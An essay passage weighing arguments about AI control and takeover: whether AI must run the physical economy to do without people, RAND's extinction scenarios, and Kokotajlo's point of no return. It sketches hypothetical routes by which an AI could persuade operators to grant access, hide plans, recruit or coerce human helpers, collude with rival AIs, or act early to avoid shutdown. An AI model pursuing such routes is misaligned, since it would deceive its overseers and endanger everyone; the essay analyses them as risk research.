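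The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better, but expects control to fail later. It explains why with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Organisations with enemies like that have to secure their computers and also make sure that their own staff aren't working for the other side, which is the counterpart of alignment. AI defenders don't solve the problem if they are misaligned too. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

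Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer this reply point by point because they felt that the two sides were talking past each other. Their guide addresses self-improvement, diffusion and forecasting, but not the comparison with espionage. How worrying that comparison is depends on how far AI will surpass people who have AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will not surpass them by much, and say this is why control is manageable. If they are wrong, the ordinary defences they recommend would be used against an opponent that nobody designed them for.

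Narayanan and Kapoor's safety case also depends on people choosing not to hand over power to AI. In his keynote, Narayanan considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He says this would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were aligned, and that preventing it will take hard political work. He and Kapoor expect markets to help, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars, where the companies with worse safety records did worse commercially. Their own counterexample is social media, where companies neglected safety and prospered, partly because it is hard to trace a given harm to one product. So companies that control AI poorly will suffer commercially only where customers or regulators can see what went wrong.

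Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. They think nuclear war is different because more research is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction is incoherent. Future facts could settle the question of nuclear war too, and forecasters disagree widely about it. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Even if the distinction holds, a speculative risk need not be small. Astronomers took the asteroid seriously enough to keep measuring it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want AI risk to be studied in the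 same way. They also want resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are one test of whether capability turns into power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and skills that come only with practice. If so, access to a very knowledgeable model should not make an untrained person much more dangerous.

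In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the set. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this result, since the models could explain biology but the novices still had to do the laboratory work themselves.

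But a trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. If half the novices had AI, and AI raised the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent, a trial with 153 people would fail to find a significant difference about half the time. The trial also used old models, and later ones are far more capable, at least at software.

Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. They already have the practical skills that the novices in the trial lacked, so they might gain more from a model that supplied missing knowledge. The trial supports the claim that knowledge alone does not give an untrained person the power to do harm, but it does not show that AI adds little to what a skilled team could do.

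### AI against human forecasters

The other test is of the claim that AI will not far surpass people who have good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. In many tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

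The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit on forecasting accuracy to be at the human level. It suggested that someone making the same argument in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found "superforecasters" who did better than the pundits, and teams with better methods later surpassed individual superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a fixed limit, and that better data and training, including training that draws on AI research, can improve forecasts. They claim only that much more computing power gives AI no decisive advantage over a trained team with simple tools.

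AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. A second Metaculus result is a closer match to the prediction because it compares teams. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions answered from May to August. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

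The prediction has technically held, since AI has matched a trained team but not meaningfully beaten it. The bots made up nearly 20 points in a year and then gained almost nothing from spring to summer, as one would expect if both teams were near a limit. One season is too short to tell whether they are. If the AI Futures Project is right, the bots should soon pull clearly ahead, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that they will stay roughly level.

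Bots that tie with professionals in accuracy also have the advantage of speed and numbers. Ten professionals can study only so many questions in a summer, while anyone with enough computer chips can run thousands of copies of a bot that forecasts equally well. The AI Futures Project argues more generally that even AI systems no cleverer than the best humans would work many times faster, and people could copy them at will.

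The prediction about persuasion matters more to the case for control, but forecasting contests don't test it. An AI that could reliably persuade its operators to act against their own interests could get them to give it access, money or equipment. That would turn its capability into power, however carefully they had limited its permissions at the start.

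## Whether AI must run the physical economy before it can do without people

An AI that talked its operators into giving it money and access would still need people to build things for it and keep its chips running. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 essay in his newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee treats this dependence as a reason for calm. He finds it entirely plausible that AI will reach human ability and then speed up its own improvement, but he doubts that intelligence alone would let an AI take over the world. That would also take labour, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them.

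Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could power a new kind of weapon, but he couldn't build one himself. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and spent billions of dollars over six years, and when the bombs were ready, President Truman decided how to use them. Lee argues that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would be in Szilard's position. It would need accomplices who worked for months or years and hid the work from their friends and families, and he finds it hard to imagine how an AI could inspire such loyalty.

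The Manhattan Project supports only part of this argument. Most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so the project did not depend on their loyalty to that goal. An AI with money might hire people in the same way, giving each a task that looked harmless. But the project does show how hard it is for an inventor to keep control of a weapon that other people build. The government employed the workers, owned the factories and guarded the finished bombs, so it controlled how the bombs were used.

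Lee also argued that AI depends on people for upkeep. If an AI tricked a laboratory into making a virus that killed everyone, the dead would include the large staffs at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon who constantly fix the internet. The internet would soon stop, and so would any AI connected to it. Robots could not take over the repairs, because most of them do one job in one factory and need people to repair them. Lee concluded that an AI takeover would take decades, which would leave people plenty of time to change course.

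Hacking might give an AI control of machines that people have already built, but Lee found the record of past attacks reassuring. An expert he consulted named the three most significant attacks on physical facilities in the previous 15 years. A computer worm slowed Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010, hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and an attack in 2021 closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days. Lee wrote that such attacks would still be only a nuisance if AI made them 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging. That would mean about 20 a year, some cutting off power to two million people. The Ukrainian blackout lasted only a few hours because workers bypassed the computers to restore power. If power companies replaced those workers with AI, a similar attack could cause a much longer blackout.

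### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Ajeya Cotra calls AI that no longer depends on people "self-sufficient". In January 2026 she defined self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first the AIs would have to use robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. They could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but only for a time. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. To keep growing, they would need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short. They might also have to protect themselves from rare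 disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Whether AI could do without people depends on how far they have deployed it as well as on its capabilities. Cotra imagines an AI that could build and maintain power plants by operating robots, in a world where people still do that work. If everyone died, the AI would have the skills to run the grid but might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed.

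Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is a better milestone to forecast because she expects the AI industry to automate itself soon after it becomes able to. AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier automates too slowly, an AI company can move into the supplier's business. She also expects older AI systems to be doing much of the work by then, so companies will only need to replace them with better ones.

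These reasons are most convincing for chip designers and AI companies, and weaker for mines and electricity grids, which an AI company can't easily take over or rebuild. AI can't be self-sufficient until every essential part of the supply chain works without people, so the timing depends on whichever part takes longest to automate.

To do without people, AI would need more than chip factories and power stations. A quartz mine needs trucks, and the trucks need tyres, which also have to be made. But AI would not have to run the whole economy, since it has no use for farms, hospitals or schools. The stronger form of the deployment view holds that AI must run most of the economy before it can cause a catastrophe. This is roughly right about what AI would need to outlive humanity, if "most of the economy" means heavy industry and transport.

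### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A sector can use a lot of AI and still be far from able to do without people. Cotra defined three thresholds for how close a sector is in another 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce any output there without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human playing alongside a computer can do no better than agree with all its moves.

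A hypothetical quartz mine shows how the thresholds differ. The figures are in tonnes a day, and people working without AI still have their ordinary machinery.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI without people | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 110 | 1 | 60 |
| Parity | 150 | 70 | 60 |
| Supremacy | 300 | 310 | 60 |

Before adequacy, the mine would lose 40 per cent of its output without AI and 100 per cent without people. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and AI make each other more productive. Cotra gives the example of farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without modern machines, but the machines would sit idle without farmers.

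At parity, the mine would lose 60 per cent of its output without AI and 53 per cent without people. The owner would still want to employ people, because they add 80 tonnes a day. The owner would do better with no workers only at supremacy.

To survive without people, AI needs only adequacy, but in every essential sector at once. If chip factories had reached parity but the quartz mine still couldn't run without people, the AIs could make no more chips once the stock of quartz ran out.

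People might not notice when a sector reaches adequacy. In the example, total output rises by a tenth and every miner still has a job. Nobody would hand the mine over to AI to get one tonne a day instead of 110, so nobody would find out that AI could run it. Cotra makes the same point about AI research. She expects AI to reach adequacy there within a couple of years and would not be very surprised if it already had.

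She expects AI to master research first, and then to learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. She thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on an automated military and AI systems could easily take over the world. AI would have become self-sufficient well before then.

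### Robots, repairs and human helpers

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly about why today's humanoid robots are of so little use. Lee mainly blames their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is the software that controls the robots. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful.

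Surgical robots are some evidence for Cotra's view. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that one such robot, operated by a person, can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. Its hardware is therefore precise enough for delicate work when something intelligent controls it. But a surgical robot does not have to walk to a broken pump and crawl under it. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

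The number of robots is another constraint. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. World production of these gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if manufacturers used them for nothing else.

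Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become much more useful and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Lee thinks replacing people would take 100 million to a billion robots. Building the first 100 million would take ten years at 10 million a year, or about three if output kept doubling every year. Three years would fit Cotra's forecast, but ten would make it hard to meet. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which would make Cotra's forecast easier to meet.

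Lee's strongest argument is about repair. The number of robots that factories can keep in service is

robots in service = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts ten years, 100 million will be in service. If each robot lasts a week and nobody can repair it, there will be only about 190,000. Durability therefore matters as much as the number of factories. Lee cites Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches on pavements. Six years ago the robots worked well and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits are among the reasons.

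Lee also expects companies to keep people for the last 1 per cent of many jobs. A robot fixed to the factory floor that does most of a task, with a person carrying parts to it, may cost less than a humanoid that can do everything. If so, robots could spread through the economy for decades without making AI self-sufficient. He would take a rapid rise in useful humanoids as a sign that he was wrong.

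AI would also need tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because chips are in such short supply. She adds that a more intelligent AI could experiment, doing the job badly at first and then improving. But the training she describes depends on companies having already put AI to work in the factories, where it would learn what the workers know. An AI that had never worked there would have to rely on experiments, which take time.

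Cotra and Lee agree that AI could get by with some human help long before it could do without people entirely. Cotra suggests a population of AIs that depends on a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AIs tell them. Lee thinks a thousand is far too few. If the AIs need metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and people are also needed at telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. He guesses that the AIs would need tens of millions of people, though he is unsure.

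Nobody has counted how many people today's AI depends on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and wants researchers to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that construction takes about 5 person-years of labour for each megawatt of new data-centre capacity and 6 for each megawatt of generation. At those rates, building 50 gigawatts of each would take about 550,000 person-years. That covers only construction, not mining the materials or making the chips. AIs whose only goal was to survive could manage with fewer people, because they could stop building.

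An AI that needed tens of millions of human helpers would have to win over as many people as live in a whole country. If it needed only a few hundred, it could bribe or threaten them, or find people who wanted it to win.

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already do this using common elements, so no law of nature rules it out. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. In his 2023 essay he noted that scientists reviewing the engineer Eric Drexler's proposed molecular machines in 2006 could not predict whether they would work, and that he knew of no meaningful progress since. Computer chips, the smallest devices companies make today, require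 factories that cost billions of dollars. Cotra gives this route a substantial chance, which is one reason she expects self-sufficient AI so much sooner than Lee does.

### Killing everyone and surviving

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon shut down. If any of its goals depended on its own survival, it would have a strong reason to wait until it could operate without people.

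If AI has to be self-sufficient before it can kill everyone, it can't be more likely to kill everyone within ten years than to become self-sufficient in that time. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency below 10 per cent even over 20 years. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. If he has AI in mind as the cause, he and Lee can't both be right unless AI could kill everyone before it is self-sufficient.

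In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to describe one. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction and ignored whether it would try.

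Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are so numerous and spread out that some would probably survive. The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill all but one person in two million to leave only 4,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost that deadly, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

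Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to get help from people while hiding its plans, and the ability to carry on without people. So even an AI that didn't care about its own survival would need to outlast society long enough to find the last survivors. The infrastructure that AI now depends on would probably fail before then, according to the RAND report as described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

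Greenhouse gases may be an exception. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred megatons, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the Earth uninhabitable. Once released, the gases would keep warming the planet even if no AI were running. The Sociable's account of the report lists three minimum requirements for this route, and the AI's ability to survive without people is not one of them. But the AI would first have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale without anyone discovering why.

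The RAND findings are also less reassuring about catastrophe than about extinction. A nuclear war that killed billions of people would be a catastrophe even if some survived. An AI, or a person using AI, would not need to survive the war to start it.

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks AI could outlive humanity with very little preparation. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts a new kind of AI that learns roughly as the brain does. He expects it to match a human while running on about one gaming chip, so the world would already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. Such an AI would also need no special training to use robots, because it could learn to steer an unfamiliar one within a few hours, as a person can.

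Suppose everyone dies, and one such AI is left with a chip, a solar panel and two robots. The robots can repair each other. They gather more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips may last for decades. The AIs would have that time to learn to make new ones, perhaps with simple methods that are too slow for companies to use today.

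The obvious objection is that the chips, solar panels and robots all come from a worldwide supply chain that would no longer exist without people. The electricity grid would fail within days or weeks without staff, and robots would wear out long before the AIs could make spare parts. This is a strong reason to doubt that today's most capable models could survive, since they run in large data centres that need the grid. It is a much weaker objection to an AI that fits on one chip with its own solar panel. The case for quick self-sufficiency therefore depends mostly on Byrnes's prediction about how little computing power AI will need. He doesn't expect large language models, the kind of AI that now leads the field, ever to make such self-sufficiency possible.

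Even if Byrnes is right, an AI that acted with two robots would take a huge risk, since if one broke in a fall, the AI could have nothing to repair the other. Waiting until the world had millions of robots would be far safer for the AI. It might act early only if it expected people to shut it down or a rival AI to get ahead of it.

Byrnes's scenario requires almost no deployment of the dangerous AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still testing it, in a world much like today's. But the scenario requires people to have already built large numbers of chips, solar panels and robots around the world, which they could do for other reasons.

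### Ruling over people who still do the work

People who give a probability of "doom" often do not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean that civilisation collapses or that humanity loses control of society. An AI that wanted control would not need to kill the people it relied on for work. Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work.

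The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, makes this its main criticism of RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The Observatory argues that conquerors need only show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and that an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

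The example shows how few people a conqueror may have to kill, but Germany also had an army in the country that could carry out its threats and then occupy the towns. An AI without robots would need human soldiers and police, or another credible threat, such as a deadly virus or control of weapons. So Lee's question about how an AI would find loyal helpers is still a good one. His argument about data-centre staff is much less relevant here, because the staff would be alive and at work.

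Human rulers depend on their subjects too. Dictators can't grow all the food or run the railways themselves, yet some have stayed in power for decades. Their subjects could bring the country to a halt if they all stopped working at once, but anyone who stops alone risks punishment. An AI ruler would be more vulnerable in one respect, since workers at a power station might be able to switch it off. It could protect itself by running copies in many countries, so that no single group of workers could stop them all.

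Lee's forecasts are less reassuring about this kind of takeover than about extinction. He thinks AI could in theory run a whole society, with people wearing cameras and earpieces to carry out its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live like that. For that decade or more, their protection would be this refusal, since the AI would already be able to make the decisions.

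An AI in power could also use people to end its dependence on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to help build the first advanced general-purpose robots, with AI designing the robots and managing the workers. They are describing ordinary economic growth, but an AI ruler could give workers the same orders. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine-run industry in space, says that dependence on people can decline gradually, and suggests that such an industry would take several decades to a century to build. An AI with firm control could wait that long, and each new robot would leave its subjects less able to resist.

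## Whether control could be lost before the economy speeds up

If an AI took power while people still did the work, economic statistics might show no sign of it. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that people could pass the point of no return years before AI speeds up world economic growth. He was answering colleagues who used growth to judge how near transformative AI was and how suddenly it would arrive. Some had told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to output.

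He thinks it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return comes first, but he accepts that growth could speed up at the same time or years earlier. He is more confident that growth is a poor guide to the danger.

### What the point of no return is

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo notes that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, could come long before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon build and release their own. In another, weaker AI systems are already spreading through the economy and making so much money that politicians refuse to slow them down. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years.

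Passing the point of no return is not itself a catastrophe, and one might never follow. If the risk from AI were 20 per cent on that day, people would be left with roughly that risk. A catastrophe might also come only years later, after AI had spread through the economy. The deployment view could therefore be right about when catastrophe becomes possible, even if the last good chance to prevent it came much earlier.

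Nobody can observe the point of no return directly, because it depends on what people could still have achieved if they had tried. This makes Kokotajlo's claim hard to test, even afterwards.

### Arrival plus delay

Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's capabilities, but perhaps of different ones. AI first has to acquire the relevant skills, and then some time passes before they have their effect. Let D be the year in which AI acquires skills that could bring about a point of no return, and d the delay before they do. Let E be the year in which it acquires the skills to speed up the world economy, and e the delay before growth rises. Then

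point of no return = D + d

faster growth = E + e

The point of no return comes first if D + d is less than E + e, or equivalently if D − E is less than e − d. This can happen even if the dangerous skills arrive after the economic ones, as long as they take effect quickly enough to make up for arriving later. Three invented cases illustrate this.

| Case | D | d | Point of no return | E | e | Faster growth |
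|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of no return first | 2031 | 1 year | 2032 | 2029 | 8 years | 2037 |
| Growth first | 2036 | 1 year | 2037 | 2029 | 4 years | 2033 |
| Both together | 2033 | 2 years | 2035 | 2030 | 5 years | 2035 |

In the first case, AI becomes able to speed up the economy two years before it becomes able to threaten anyone's control, but the point of no return still comes five years before growth rises. If firms took only two years to put AI to work, growth would rise in 2031, before the point of no return.

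Slower AI progress overall would delay the dates D and E equally, so it would not change which comes first. Changing any single input by one year changes the gap between them by one year. The most important input is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values, which is probably e, the delay before growth.

In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it is under 3 years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under 10. If Kokotajlo is right that takeovers can be quick, d might be a year or two. The difference between D and E is harder to estimate. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives about even odds that AI will go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive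 tasks to all of them in under three years. If the economic and dangerous skills both arrive within that period, D and E are less than three years apart, and with a growth delay of five years, the point of no return would usually come first.

But e, the delay in the sum, is probably shorter than Alexander's figures suggest, because world growth could noticeably increase well before AI does half of all knowledge work.

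Kokotajlo says variance and uncertainty support his view, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the point of no return and the economic speedup to happen at the same time. That is fair, since two events with separate causes and delays will seldom coincide. But uncertainty alone gives no reason to expect the point of no return *first*. For that, Kokotajlo needs reasons to think that the dangerous skills will come early or take effect quickly.

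### Routes to an early point of no return

A political or military takeover might happen faster than an economic boom, partly because the skills for politics or war might be easier to develop than the skills for speeding up the whole economy. One AI advising a political faction might also be enough for a takeover, even if it were expensive. And a takeover could skip the slow steps of economic growth, in which firms have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established rivals. By comparison, the conquistador Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

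Kokotajlo presents these reasons as possibilities. The third is the best supported, because slow diffusion is well documented. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will stay under control, also expect its economic effects to take decades. Their economic argument makes e large in the sum, which supports Kokotajlo's conclusion. To reject that conclusion, they have to argue that D is far off or never comes.

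An AI might not need to rule anyone at first. Kokotajlo argues that once it has neutralised the people who would stop it, delay helps it. If its developers used an alignment method that failed, the AI would only have to persuade those in charge that the method had worked and that the method's critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. In 2020 Kokotajlo described these critics as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. They now include professional evaluators such as METR, which makes them harder to dismiss. A company that scoffed at the risk could also neutralise the critics itself, by using its own AI tools to win the argument.

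Persuasion tools could do similar damage even if AI were good at very little else. In Kokotajlo's example, the factions with the most money and data use these tools to make public debate so partisan that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously. Economic growth could stay at 3 per cent throughout. This route is plausible but vague, since nobody can say how bad public debate would have to become, or whether it could recover. People who wanted more caution could also use the tools.

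In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep the best AI for themselves and sell little of it. The delay (e) between AI being able to speed up economic growth and growth speeding up would then be very long. Hoarding would not be dangerous unless the hoarded AI was, but it would mean that people could not rely on faster growth as a warning.

Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo writes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but none can speed up world growth. "Dozens" is doubtful if he means human extinction, since RAND's researchers found no plausible way to cause it even with every nuclear weapon in the world. The comparison is more convincing for mass death. A large nuclear power could kill many millions of people in a day, but no government knows how to triple the growth rate of the world economy.

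Control could also be lost before the economy speeds up if AI improves very quickly. By the time one generation has spread far enough to raise economic growth, its developers may have built several better ones, and one of these may be dangerous almost at once.

### The European conquests as a precedent

Kokotajlo uses European expansion as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already fairly clear by then that they would dominate the world and that others could do little about it. Yet historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world economic growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

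He uses this to argue against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has compared the arrival of advanced AI to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the comparison held, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years, and a warning based on growth would come that late.

Growth was probably no longer normal in 1700. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates doubling times for world output from the researcher David Roodman's data: 539 years for the period up to 1500, 223 years for the period up to 1820, and 83 years for the period up to 1870. Growth was therefore more than twice as fast between 1500 and 1820 as in the centuries before, though these figures don't show how much of the increase came before 1700.

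Growth may also have changed earlier in the conquering countries than in the world average. Between 1500 and 1700, Britain's population grew almost three times as fast as it had over the previous five centuries. Spain had conquered much of the Americas by then, but its population grew only slightly faster than before. The precedent therefore fits Spain better than Britain, although population is only a rough stand-in for output.

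Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies, says that people could probably find others that fit better, and wonders what the historical equivalent of an alignment failure would be. He begins his earlier post on the conquistadors, AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by saying that he is not a historian and has not investigated the cases in detail. He adds that they do not prove anything about AI.

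Europeans had already deployed their ships widely by 1700, having sent fleets, soldiers and traders around the world for two centuries. If the precedent is sound, it shows that a technology can decide who holds power before it speeds up growth, but not that it can do so before people deploy it widely.

### More ways to be useful than to seize power

Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return. If so, AI should become useful in some of these ways first, and growth should rise at least a little before a point of no return. He replies that speeding up the world economy would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent. By then, he thinks, AI might well have the skills to cause at least one kind of point of no return.

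The reply depends on the dangerous skills being few, or on AI acquiring them early. Suppose there are ten routes to a point of no return, each needing its own set of three skills, and AI masters tasks in random order. When AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, the chance that it has all three skills for a given route is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. The chance that it has all three for at least one of the ten routes is 1 − (1 − 0.027)^10, or 24 per cent.

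| Share of tasks AI can do | Chance that a route is open, if each needs 3 skills | Chance that a route is open, if each needs 10 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 0.006% |
| 60% | 91% | 6% |
| 85% | over 99% | 89% |

If each route to seizing control requires three skills, Kokotajlo's reply is reasonable. If each requires ten, it fails badly, and the danger arises only when AI can do most tasks. These results assume that AI masters tasks in random order, but real AI is strongest in the technical fields most useful for seizing control. Its skills also tend to improve together, because they come from the same model. Both facts make it more likely that AI would have every skill a route requires when it can do only 30 per cent of tasks.

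Davidson's view is closer to the bottom row. He expects AI to be able to do more than 60 per cent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it can disempower humanity. He reasons that developers train AI to be useful and mostly don't train it to take over the world, and that people will be trying to make money from AI while trying to prevent a takeover.

Davidson's percentages refer to tasks AI could readily do, while Kokotajlo's 30 per cent refers to tasks it has already automated. AI might be able to do 85 per cent of cognitive tasks when firms have automated only 6 per cent. Davidson would then be right about AI's skills, and Kokotajlo about the order of events. Kokotajlo also concedes something to the deployment view, since an economy in which AI did 30 per cent of all tasks would already be using it widely.

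### Christiano's expectation of visible growth

Christiano expects the economy to change dramatically before AI becomes powerful enough to take over. He made a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate, which people would almost certainly notice.

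Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has nearly as large an effect. History offers some support. According to AI Impacts, whenever world output has doubled in some number of years since 3000 BC, it seems to have first doubled over a period four times as long, even during the Industrial Revolution. The only apparent exceptions were earlier.

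The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this argument in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects world output to stay on its usual path until an AI kills everyone, with no period of rapid growth first. His main reason is that an AI that is almost good enough at something often achieves very little. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it strikes. An AI that can design a vaccine in an hour hardly makes the vaccine available sooner if people can already design one in a day and regulators take most of the remaining time.

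The vaccine example explains why a slightly worse AI might have little economic effect, but it is less convincing for AI in general, because many uses, such as writing software, need no regulator's permission. Yudkowsky would have to argue that these uses are too small to noticeably raise world output, or that dangerous AI arrives before they can grow.

Christiano could also be right about how the economy will grow but wrong that the growth would serve as a warning. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought persuades the government that its safeguards are adequate, and the point of no return passes. Restrictions and a shortage of computing power then hold the AI back for years. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which meets Christiano's test, but this growth comes too late to warn anyone.

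### Capability gains and economic impact at different speeds

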